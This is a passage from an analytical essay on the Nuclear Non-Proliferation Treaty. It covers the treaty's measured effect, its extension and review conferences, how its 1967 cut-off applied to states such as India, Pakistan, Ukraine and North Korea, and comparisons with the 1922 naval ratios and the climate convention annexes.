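The end of the Cold War is a harder problem for the collusion theory. The Washington research centre CSIS, in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, finds the theory convincing for the Cold War but points out that the treaty outlived the rivalry that supposedly sustained it. France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War. Craig and his co-authors argue that the rivalry had protected states that refused to join, because each superpower needed friends, and that after the Soviet collapse these states had no other patron and the United States could press them all. Coe and Vaynman's theory may therefore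 explain how the treaty came about better than why it lasted.

### What forecasters expected

The most familiar evidence for the treaty is a forecast Kennedy made in March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons. He told a news conference that he saw a possibility that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" would have them in the 1970s. Today nine countries do: the five nuclear-weapon States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American and Russian, according to estimates quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

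The large gap between 25 and nine does not show how much the treaty contributed. Kennedy's figures were closer to a warning than a prediction, because he was describing a danger he wanted governments to prevent. They also came before other changes that might have held the number down, including American guarantees to allies and the falling prestige of the bomb.

Lists of named countries are a better check on the forecasts than Kennedy's range. Of the eleven countries that observers considered capable in the mid-1960s, only India and Israel have nuclear weapons today. Of the four that Rostow named in 1968, only India does. The observers overestimated how many rich, technically advanced countries would build weapons, and they missed Pakistan and North Korea, two poorer countries that each had a dangerous enemy. The other nine countries on the list were all either under American protection or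 armed neutrals in Europe, which suggests that a country's security situation mattered more than its technical ability.

The record of the treaty's members is more direct evidence. As CSIS points out, no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew three years before its first test in 2006.

Iraq came close to spoiling this record. After the Gulf War of 1991, investigators found that Iraq, a member in good standing, had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms that the IAEA regards as enough for one bomb. Experts later concluded that it might have been less than a year from a test. IAEA inspectors had missed the programme because they checked only the material that a state declared, a weakness that the war exposed. The agency then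 made the treaty more effective by looking for undeclared material as well, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers. CSIS counted 133 countries that had concluded the agreement.

### Members compared with non-members

Countries that joined the treaty pursue the bomb less often than those that did not, but this could be because the countries that signed were those that did not want it. In that case the treaty would reflect their restraint rather than cause it, as the American political scientist Richard Betts has argued. Economists call this a selection problem.

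CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* uses three imaginary countries to show why the treaty's effect is so hard to measure. The first never wanted the bomb and signs happily, so the treaty changes nothing. The second wants the bomb but signs under pressure from allies or to get help with nuclear power, then finds that inspectors would catch it if it tried to build one. In the third, one government signs and a later one regrets it, but leaving would reveal its plans. The treaty constrains the second and third countries, but a researcher cannot tell them from the first because all three say they never wanted the bomb.

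Of 13 statistical studies that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six found that treaty membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when many of the programmes began and ended, so coding a handful of cases differently can change a result.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to get round the selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, based on its other characteristics, then matched members with non-members that were similar in these respects, treating each country in each year as a separate observation. In a regression on the matched sample, the annual probability that a country would pursue nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. If those rates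 held for ten years, about half of the non-members would start a programme, compared with about one in nine members.

Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. A government that secretly wants the bomb hides the evidence, so two countries may look alike in the data but differ in whether they want it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the result makes it hard to argue that the treaty had none.

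Another statistical study follows countries through the stages from pursuing a nuclear weapon to acquiring or abandoning it. According to its abstract, posted by the Rising Powers Initiative, an American research programme, the nonproliferation regime discourages countries without a weapons programme from starting one, but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. If this is right, most of the regime's benefit comes from countries that never start.

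Alliances and sanctions are the main rival explanations. Bell (2023) argues that American military and economic power, and America's position in the civil nuclear industry, changed what states stood to gain from the bomb. The United States rewarded some countries for abstaining and punished others for continuing. West Germany and Japan had American protection before there was a treaty to sign. Brands wonders whether West Germany and South Korea relied on the American guarantee itself or on the troops stationed there to support it.

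These explanations overlap with the treaty's own effects. The treaty has no enforcement mechanism, so punishment depends on other governments, and inspections help them decide when to act. IAEA reports from 2003 exposed much of Iran's secret programme, for example, and sanctions followed. A state that had signed could not easily object to outsiders' questions about its nuclear activities. But governments also acted without the treaty's help, as when Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007 that inspectors had largely missed. The evidence suggests that the treaty made American pressure easier to apply and better targeted, but not that the treaty would have worked without that pressure.

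### Why the lower tier agreed, in 1968 and in 1995

Hunt shows that governments had different reasons to sign in 1968. Allies of the superpowers kept their security arrangements and gained access to nuclear technology. Ambitious regional powers could still enrich uranium or separate plutonium under safeguards, which would leave them close to a weapon if they changed their minds. Most other countries had little prospect of making a bomb, so they could accept non-nuclear status, and they wanted their stronger neighbours to accept it too. Afghanistan, Nepal, Burma, Sri Lanka, Malaysia and Indonesia, for example, had no alliance to protect them if India built nuclear weapons.

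Iran's ambassador, Mehdi Vakil, told the UN in May 1968 that the treaty was a small step that the less powerful nations would have to lead, and that this was not "a bad role in which to be cast". Other countries took longer to accept the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed" and joined only after the Cold War.

The non-nuclear states had their best chance to renegotiate in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ran out. At a conference in New York they agreed to make the treaty permanent and received three things in return. The first was a stronger review process, with preparatory meetings in the years before each conference. The second was the *Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, which called for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, talks on ending the production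 of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. The third was a resolution supporting a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which mattered most to the Arab states because Israel was outside the treaty.

Governments finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Negotiations on a treaty to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons have not begun, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. The promises to pursue these measures were political commitments, and the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not depend on whether anyone kept them.

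Craig and his co-authors regard the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a defeat for the majority. Many states wanted to make the extension conditional on progress towards disarmament, but the United States and several allies overcame them with "diplomatic arm-twisting and divide-and-rule tactics". They argue that Washington cared about the spread of nuclear weapons because each new nuclear power would limit its own freedom of action. They slightly overstate their case when they say that Washington rejected the demand for the nuclear powers to recommit to disarmament, since the *Principles* repeat the promise in Article VI, but they are right that the extension came without conditions.

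The non-nuclear states were also in a weak position because their only threat was to let the treaty lapse or renew it for a short period, which would have put their neighbours' promises at risk along with those of the five nuclear states. A country that had joined because it feared its neighbour could hardly carry out that threat. This supports the defenders' claim that the non-nuclear states value the treaty, but it explains why the five could concede so little in return for making it permanent.

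### The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026

Since 1995 the non-nuclear states have had to press their case mainly at the review conferences, which are held roughly every five years and can adopt a final document only by consensus. The last conference to adopt one was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone promised in 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

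The 2026 conference ended on 22 May, after four weeks, without a vote on the draft. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said he did not put it forward because he could see there was no consensus. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". A major reason for the lack of consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Americans insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Negotiators had also removed a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February.

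Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that such meetings should not focus on regional issues. This gives the list's defenders some support, because nobody blocked agreement in order to reopen the list of five. The treaty also remains in force whether or not a conference agrees, and AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) gives the number of parties as 191. But nuclear-weapon states blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022, and one of them was a party to the main quarrel in 2026. The non-nuclear-weapon states gave up their power to end the treaty in exchange for a better review process, but the nuclear-weapon states can stop that process from agreeing on anything.

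### What the date added to the treaty

Defenders usually credit the treaty as a whole. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Robert Einhorn, a former American official, names the norm against proliferation, export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions. None of these depends on the cut-off date. The IAEA could inspect Japan in the same way if the treaty had named five nuclear powers instead of setting a date. In 1967, Latin American governments banned nuclear weapons from their whole region in the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Mexico's Alfonso García Robles told the UN a year later that the treaty's lack of discriminatory features made it "far superior" to the NPT draft. But none of its members had a nuclear arsenal to give up, while a worldwide treaty with one rule for everybody would have required the superpowers to disarm first.

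The cut-off date helped the two governments agree on a class of nuclear states that included them and excluded any later ones. Statistics cannot show how much the date reduced spread. Fuhrmann and Lupu could compare treaty members with non-members, but the same date applied to both groups, which leaves no countries without it for comparison.

The historical evidence is only indirect. No government is known to have tested a weapon in the hope of becoming a nuclear-weapon State under the treaty. Defenders of the closed list would expect this, though few governments may ever have been tempted. India tested in 1974 and again in 1998 knowing that the treaty would not recognise it, so the lack of a reward did not stop a country with strong motives of its own. The cut-off date may also have done harm, because it gave India one more reason to stay out, and Pakistan was unlikely to join without India.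 Both countries therefore built their weapons without accepting the inspections the treaty requires.

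## How the 1967 line was applied to states near or beyond it

Ten states besides the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain have built nuclear weapons or had Soviet ones on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. The 1967 cut-off includes France and China as nuclear-weapon States but excludes South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Israel, North Korea, India and Pakistan. None of the ten has ever changed status. But other governments have treated the eight excluded states very differently from one another, and India has gained most of the advantages in civil nuclear trade that the five nuclear-weapon States have.

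### France and China

According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2025), China joined on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August. Both had stayed out for more than two decades, China because it considered the treaty discriminatory. Since both had tested before 1967, they joined as nuclear-weapon States.

Joining the treaty was mostly a formality for France, which had promised in 1968 to behave as if it were a member. China took on a larger obligation, because Article I now barred it from helping any non-nuclear-weapon State to build a bomb. That category included Pakistan, which India accused China of helping.

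### South Africa

South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991. Two years later its government admitted that it had secretly built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before joining. It had never acknowledged a test, and any test would have come after the 1967 cut-off, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon State. By dismantling the devices first, it avoided the contradiction that Shaker described, in which a new member is bound not to make weapons it already has.

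The Arms Control Association links South Africa's decision to give up its bombs to the approaching end of apartheid, which probably explains it better than the closed list does. The list may still have made the choice easier, because South Africa could not have kept its bombs and had them recognised. The historian Mariana Budjeryn (2022) calls such decisions "exceedingly rare" in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*. The only other countries that have given up nuclear weapons on their territory are Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

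### Ukraine and the Soviet inheritance

Article IX(3) does not say what happens when a nuclear-weapon State breaks up. In 1967 the United States had told its allies that a federated Europe could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members, but that addressed states merging. When the Soviet Union split into fifteen countries in 1991, Russia took over its place as a nuclear-weapon State. The wording of the definition did not require this. If the location of the explosion had counted, Kazakhstan would have had the better claim, because the first Soviet test took place there in 1949.

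Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil. It had already renounced nuclear weapons in its sovereignty declaration of July 1990. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, attributes that decision partly to the Chernobyl disaster and partly to a wish to break military ties with Moscow. In May 1992 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol, promising to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon States.

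Ukraine's leaders then claimed that their country, as a successor to the Soviet Union, was as entitled to the arsenal as Russia, and they wanted compensation for giving it up, Budjeryn writes in the Arms Control Association's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*. She calls Ukraine a "square peg" in an order that recognised five nuclear powers. A Ukrainian paper of the period, in a collection at the National Security Archive, argued that under the treaty the country could be defined as neither a nuclear nor a non-nuclear state, because the weapons were on its territory but it had never had operational control of them.

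This reading of the treaty was wrong, because there is no third category, but it was useful in the negotiations. When Ukraine's parliament ratified START, the American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear arms, it declared the warheads Ukrainian state property. Its resolution, published by the Berlin research centre BITS, also rejected Article V of the Lisbon Protocol, which contained the promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

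Ukraine's parliament gave way on 16 November 1994, when it voted 301 to 8 to join the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon State, according to Arms Control Today's *Ukraine accedes (finally) to NPT; opens way to START reductions*. On 5 December, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty* (1994) with Ukraine in Budapest. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but the memorandum had no means of enforcement. Ukraine registered it with the United Nations in October 2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea.

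Ukraine's claim brought it security assurances but not the status of a nuclear-weapon State. It did not control the weapons and could not easily have kept them, so the bargain was less foolish than it may look after Russia's invasions. But Russia, a nuclear-weapon State, broke a promise it had made in exchange for Ukraine's acceptance of non-nuclear status, and other governments may trust such promises less as a result.

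### Israel and North Korea

The Arms Control Association estimates that Israel secretly became able to build a nuclear device around 1967, but Israel has never acknowledged an explosion, so it is a non-nuclear-weapon State under the treaty. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. The closed list gives it no reason to change this policy, since an admission would bring pressure from its neighbours but no recognition under the treaty.

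*Engaging India, Israel and Pakistan in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Nielsen, 2007) reviews ten proposals for dealing with the three states. Jenny Nielsen argues that they could become nuclear-weapon States only through an amendment, which she considers politically infeasible. One proposal, from the historian Avner Cohen, is a separate protocol that would accept all three as nuclear states. Nielsen expected the Arab states and Iran to denounce it as a double standard, and she thought that legitimising Israel's arsenal could lead states to withdraw from the treaty. In 2000 Egypt proposed an envoy to talk to Israel about joining the treaty, but France and the United States opposed the idea, partly because they did not want a precedent for work between review conferences.

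North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, but in June it suspended the notice one day before it took effect. It agreed with the United States in 1994 to give up its weapons programme, but that agreement collapsed in 2002. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that, since only one day of the old notice remained, its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

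It is doubtful whether a state can suspend its withdrawal one day before the notice period ends and complete it ten years later by waiting one more day. If North Korea's withdrawal was invalid, it is still a member and has broken Article II. If the withdrawal was valid, North Korea is outside the treaty, but members must still treat it as a non-nuclear-weapon State. Its six nuclear tests do not change its classification in either case. Uncertainty about the withdrawal is probably why the Arms Control Association counts 190 parties to the treaty and others count 191.

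### India's tests and resolution 1172

India carried out its first nuclear explosion on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful. The label made no difference under the treaty, and the explosion came too late to change India's classification.

The test hurt India's trade, because the export rule in Article III also covers sales to states outside the treaty. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026), fifteen supplier countries had been meeting in Vienna since 1971, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to work out how to apply this rule. The IAEA published their list of controlled items in September 1974, after India's explosion, but most of the work on it was done before the test.

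The direct response was to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France, then still outside the treaty. Its members agreed on common export guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978. The United States also stopped nuclear exports to India, according to *Senate Report 109-288*.

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its guidelines to require a non-nuclear-weapon State to accept "full-scope" safeguards, covering all its nuclear material, before it could buy reactors or fuel. India would not open its weapons plants to inspectors, so the group's members would not sell to it. The 1967 date therefore restricted India's nuclear trade even though India had never accepted it. Unlike France, India could not buy uranium abroad while keeping its military plants closed to inspectors.

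India tested again on 11 and 13 May 1998, Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May, and both declared themselves nuclear-weapon states. On 6 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*. Paragraph 11 recalls that under the treaty "India or Pakistan cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon State". The Council restated the treaty, without claiming to decide the matter itself, to make clear that neither the tests nor the declarations had changed the two countries' status.

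In the same resolution, the Council also called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and producing material for them, and urged them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty "without delay and without conditions". Since they could join only as non-nuclear-weapon States, this meant disarming. But the Council imposed no sanctions and set no deadline, and neither country complied. Five of the fifteen governments that voted for the resolution were permanent members with nuclear weapons.

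### The 2005 statement and the 2008 exemption

Seven years later the United States offered India many of the benefits of nuclear-weapon status without the formal status. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), issued on 18 July, Bush called India a "responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" that "should acquire the same benefits and advantages as other such states". The treaty has no such category, but the phrase let the two governments compare India with the five nuclear-weapon States without calling it one. Bush also promised to seek changes to American law and international rules so that nuclear trade with India could resume.

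In return, India promised to:

- separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civil plants under IAEA safeguards;
- sign an Additional Protocol for those civil plants;
- continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing;
- work with the United States towards a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons;
- withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that did not have it, and tighten its export controls.

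India's promise to separate its civilian and military plants is the most revealing, because among the treaty's members only the five nuclear-weapon States choose which facilities to open to inspectors. India accepted the same arrangement, except that its safeguards would be a condition of trade.

Indian officials understood the statement this way. Foreign Secretary Shyam Saran told reporters that the United States had recognised that India should have the benefits and rights of a nuclear state "for all practical purposes", according to the World Socialist Web Site (2005), a partisan outlet that opposed the deal. In Pakistan, Umer Farooq wrote in *Joining the Club* that the statement gave India virtual nuclear-weapon status. Many observers in Washington also regarded the statement as the most direct recognition of India's status up to then, according to the Congressional Research Service's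 *U.S.-India Bilateral Agreements in 2005* (2005).

Supporters of the deal argued that it would bring more of India's programme under inspection than isolation had. In *US-Indian Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, the American official Robert Joseph told the Senate that safeguards on India's civil plants would help keep nuclear material out of its weapons programme, and that the Additional Protocol would help the IAEA track proliferation elsewhere. But India chose which plants counted as civil, and imported fuel for those plants left more of its own uranium free for bombs.

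Congress passed the necessary law in December 2006. It waived three provisions of the Atomic Energy Act that restrict exports to non-nuclear-weapon States, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010) describes. India needed the waiver because American law continued to class it as a non-nuclear-weapon State.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was harder to persuade because it decides by consensus. On 22 August 2008 six governments (Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland) objected that the American proposal would undermine the treaty. Almost half the members together proposed about 50 amendments, according to WILPF (2008), an international women's peace organisation. The United States accepted some of them, and all 45 governments adopted the exemption at a second meeting in Vienna on 6 September.

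The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) exempts India alone from the rule on full-scope safeguards. Members may sell India reactors, fuel and related technology for peaceful use in civil plants under IAEA safeguards, but enrichment and reprocessing technology remains under the group's special restraints. The members adopted the exemption on the basis of India's promises, which the text lists as steps India has "voluntarily taken".

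India's government welcomed the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exemption as a "clean waiver" (Embassy of India, 2008). That was a little generous. The exemption does not specify what would happen if India tested again, but it refers to paragraph 16 of the group's guidelines, which requires members to meet after a nuclear test and decide by consensus whether to end cooperation (Pacific Forum, 2019). One government that wanted to keep selling could therefore block a joint cut-off, although every other supplier could stop its own sales.

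The exemption did not breach the treaty. Article III requires safeguards on the material a member exports, and the exemption kept that condition. The demand for safeguards on everything else in the buyer's country came from the suppliers' own guidelines, which they were free to relax. The exemption was harder to reconcile with the *Principles* that the treaty's members adopted in 1995 as part of the bargain for indefinite extension. These called for full-scope safeguards and a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons as conditions of new supply. Like the other promises made that year, this one was political, and the suppliers set it aside for India.

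The governments that adopted the exemption included all five nuclear-weapon States, which had voted for resolution 1172 ten years earlier. Belarus, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine, which had given up their weapons to join the treaty, also agreed to open nuclear trade to India, which had kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty.

India later signed nuclear cooperation agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Kazakhstan and Russia, among others, according to Daryl Kimball's *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (2016). He also notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed in 2008 that the exemption did not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon State under the treaty.

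### India's bid to join the suppliers, and Pakistan's

The exemption let India buy from the group's members but gave it no say in their rules. India wanted to join the group, and in November 2010 the Obama administration said it would support full membership. The group discussed India's membership informally from 2011, and India applied in May 2016. Because the group works by consensus, membership would have given India a veto over later changes to the guidelines and over the admission of Pakistan.

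Pakistan applied a few days after India and based its case on the 2008 precedent. Both countries were outside the treaty, both had tested in May 1998, and resolution 1172 had denied nuclear-weapon status to both in the same sentence. If India could earn an exception by separating its civil and military plants, accepting safeguards on the civil ones and controlling its exports, Pakistan could ask to do the same. The Pakistani newspaper *The Express Tribune* summed up the request as a wish for "unbiased, fair consideration" in a headline beside its report *India fails to get NSG membership* (2016).

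The United States had sponsored India's exemption but never proposed one for Pakistan. The usual reason was that A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's weapons programme, had run a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. This is a serious difference between the two countries, but the suppliers had not written it into the exemption, which names India and sets no general conditions that another state could meet or fail. Pakistan could therefore say that India had been favoured for political reasons, and several members of the group shared this concern about India's bid.

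China raised the concern as a procedural objection. Its ambassador in Vienna wrote on 7 June 2016 that treaty membership was a prerequisite for considering any applicant, and that the group should settle its approach to all countries outside the treaty before discussing any one of them. This put Pakistan and India on the same footing, which suited Pakistan. China also had an interest in Pakistan's nuclear industry. It was building reactors there without an exemption, arguing that agreements made before it joined the group in 2004 covered them.

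On 3 June, US Secretary of State John Kerry wrote to doubtful governments asking them not to block consensus on India. The Seoul plenary later that month ended without agreement. India's foreign ministry blamed "one country" and said an overwhelming number of speakers had supported its bid, and *The Express Tribune* reported that 47 of the 48 members were in favour. Kimball's account, based partly on interviews with diplomats, is more convincing. He found that some governments that supported India in public had joined China in asking for more consultation. *The Hindu* also reported that Brazil and Turkey wanted agreed criteria first.

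One of the representatives Kimball quotes said that if India joined, the group's members would have to reconsider what counted as a nuclear-weapon State, because their guidelines apply to transfers to "any non-nuclear-weapon State". They avoided this question in 2008 by making an exception for India as a customer. It would be harder to avoid if India helped administer rules that classed it as a non-nuclear-weapon State.

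China again opposed India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2017, according to Newslaundry's *China says no to India's NSG membership, again*. By mid-2026 India was still collecting endorsements. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reports that Prime Minister Modi obtained one on a visit to Bratislava.

### Why the benefits moved and the status did not

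Only an amendment to the treaty could have made India a nuclear-weapon State, and any of the five existing ones could have blocked it. Trade rules were much easier to change. The United States could waive its own law, and the 45 suppliers could revise their guidelines at a meeting without consulting the other members of the treaty. India gained only benefits that such changes could provide: access to fuel and reactors, and inspections limited to the plants it chose. Benefits that depend on the treaty's text, such as recognition and the veto over amendments, stayed with the five.

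India, which received the exemption, also had American backing, and other governments had reasons to oblige it, including its large market for reactors and uranium. Pakistan had neither advantage, but the treaty's closed list of nuclear-weapon states excludes both countries, so it gave suppliers no basis for choosing between them. Once suppliers began to make exceptions, they had no agreed test for who deserved one.

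Nielsen warned in 2007 that treating India, Israel and Pakistan as if they were nuclear-weapon States might alienate members that had kept their promises without comparable reward, and she feared that some might leave. None had left by the May 2026 review conference, which suggests that most members value the treaty for other reasons, above all for what it requires of their neighbours. Resentment is harder to measure than withdrawals, however, and the non-nuclear members had little chance to express it in 2008, when the suppliers made the decision.

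## Fixed dates and rankings in other agreements

The NPT's cut-off date has never changed, and suppliers could accommodate India only by changing rules outside the treaty. Other treaties also fix a ranking, a list or a date, and in two of them power shifted enough to break the arrangement. The four examples here, on battleships, greenhouse gases, the ozone layer and a complete ban on nuclear weapons, differ in whom the fixed terms favour and whether those terms can expire.

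### The naval ratios of 1922

After the First World War the United States and Japan went on building battleships, and Britain had to try to match them. In his speech opening a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that all three countries stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for ten years. He also wanted them to scrap some older ones and accept tonnage limits that took account of "the existing naval strength of the Powers concerned" (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921).

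Hughes counted ships still under construction by how much of the work was done. According to the Australian Press Association, which reported from the conference, a ship that was 50 percent complete counted as half. In the U.S. State Department's cable *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*, Hughes said this method put Japan nearer to 5 than to 6 for every 10 American tons, and that he had offered 6 "to be very liberal". He insisted that Washington had not chosen a ratio for Japan and had only taken the fleets as they stood.

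Japan disputed the count. Its delegates put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147, 100 and 70.5, according to the historian Tadashi Nakatani's encyclopedia article *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021). The gap between the two sets of figures probably comes from the unfinished American ships. Japan also argued from need, because its navy had calculated that it could win a war in the western Pacific only with at least 70 percent of its opponent's strength. The American navy's estimates were much the same, so Hughes's supposedly neutral rule produced a ratio that suited American war plans.

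Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, publicly asked for slightly more than 60 percent because of Japan's geographical position. Hughes replied that a ratio based on "general assumptions of national needs" would bring back competitive building. The same objection applies to Singh's case for India.

The United States and Japan argued over whether the battleship *Mutsu* was finished. The Americans classed it as unfinished and wanted Japan to scrap it, while Japanese newspapers maintained that it was already in commission. Japan kept the ship, and the treaty let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones. The negotiators of the NPT avoided disputes of this kind because it was clear which countries had exploded a nuclear bomb by the end of 1966.

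Article IV of the Washington Naval Treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limits each power's capital ship replacement tonnage, in standard displacement, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Dividing the first three figures by 105,000 gives the familiar 5:5:3 ratio. Hughes did not apply his rule to France and Italy at first, because the war had distorted the size of their fleets, and left their allowances for later negotiation.

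Britain accepted equality with the United States because it expected to finish third if the race went on. Kato accepted 60 percent over the protests of his own naval officers, partly to protect Japan's finances. In return he got Article XIX, under which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. But the Japanese newspaper *Yorozu Choho* called the limits part of an old scheme for "Anglo-Saxon domination of Asiatics", according to the New Zealand Herald's *European Navies* (1921).

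The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no graduation clause, which would have raised a state's allowance when it met a stated condition. It did provide for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. Under Article XXIII, it would last until 31 December 1936 and then continue unless one of the five powers gave two years' notice. Any of the five, including the lowest-ranked, could end the treaty for everyone this way, whereas a state that leaves the NPT ends only its own obligations.

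### Japan's notice and what lay behind it

The London Treaty of 1930 extended the ratio system to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to the *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty* entry on encyclopedia.com. Nakatani dates the open revolt of the Japanese navy's dissenters to the London conference. On 29 December 1934 Ambassador Hirosi Saito gave Secretary of State Cordell Hull notice that Japan was terminating the Washington treaty. Saito wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan's aim was "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly with it, but none agreed.

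The Japanese Foreign Office was blunter. In *Naval Treaty Denounced*, a New Zealand newspaper report on Papers Past, it called the inferior ratio "detrimental to our national prestige" and a source of lasting discontent. It wanted a common upper limit for all, set as low as possible, and Saito said Japan would discard half its navy to get one. A common limit would have ended the American and British lead. At a later US Senate hearing, reproduced on ibiblio, a witness for the treaty system described the proposal as a change from 5-5-3 to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5.

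Hull's reply appears in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), a German legal chronicle. He defended equality of security but rejected equality of arms for all nations "regardless of their varying and different defensive needs". In 1921 Hughes had refused to let Japan base its case on need. By 1934 the 1921 figures for existing strength were out of date, and Hull, as Hughes's successor, had to defend the same ratio by arguing that the United States needed more ships.

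Japan walked out of the next naval conference on 15 January 1936, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the treaty lapsed at the end of that year after a little over thirteen years in force.

How far the ranking itself caused this is disputed. Oh (2025) summarises work by Steven Ward and Rohan Mukherjee, who argue that a closed or unfair hierarchy can push a rising power to defy the existing order. The book *Ascending Order* applies one theory of status to both Japan and India, with chapters on *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period* and on India in the Cold War. The opposite view is that Japan, which had seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, had already decided to expand and would have abandoned any limit. Costlow (2022) comes close to this view in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, arguing that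 arms control typically reflects a state's willingness to limit its weapons rather than creating it.

The timing supports the second view, because Japan tolerated the ratio through the 1920s and rejected it only after its foreign policy had changed. But the ranking gave the treaty's domestic opponents an effective argument that they would not have had under a common limit. In December 1934, rumours circulated in Tokyo of a plot against Prime Minister Okada because he had been slow to denounce the treaty.

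### The climate annexes

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992, sorts its members by name. Annex I listed 35 countries and the European Economic Community. They were the members of the OECD, the organisation of richer market economies, plus Russia and other former communist states in Europe. Under Article 4(2), each of them "shall adopt national policies and take corresponding measures" against climate change, aiming to return emissions to their 1990 levels. The OECD members on a shorter list, Annex II, also had to help pay for developing countries' climate action. Unlike the 1967 date, Annex I privileged the countries it left out.

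The convention set no level of wealth or emissions at which a country would later be added to Annex I. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but neither took on its duties. Governments were to review the lists by the end of 1998, but could change a country's listing only "with the approval of the Party concerned". A country that had grown rich could therefore stay off Annex I for as long as it liked. The countries that volunteered in the following years were mostly small European states, such as Slovenia and Monaco.

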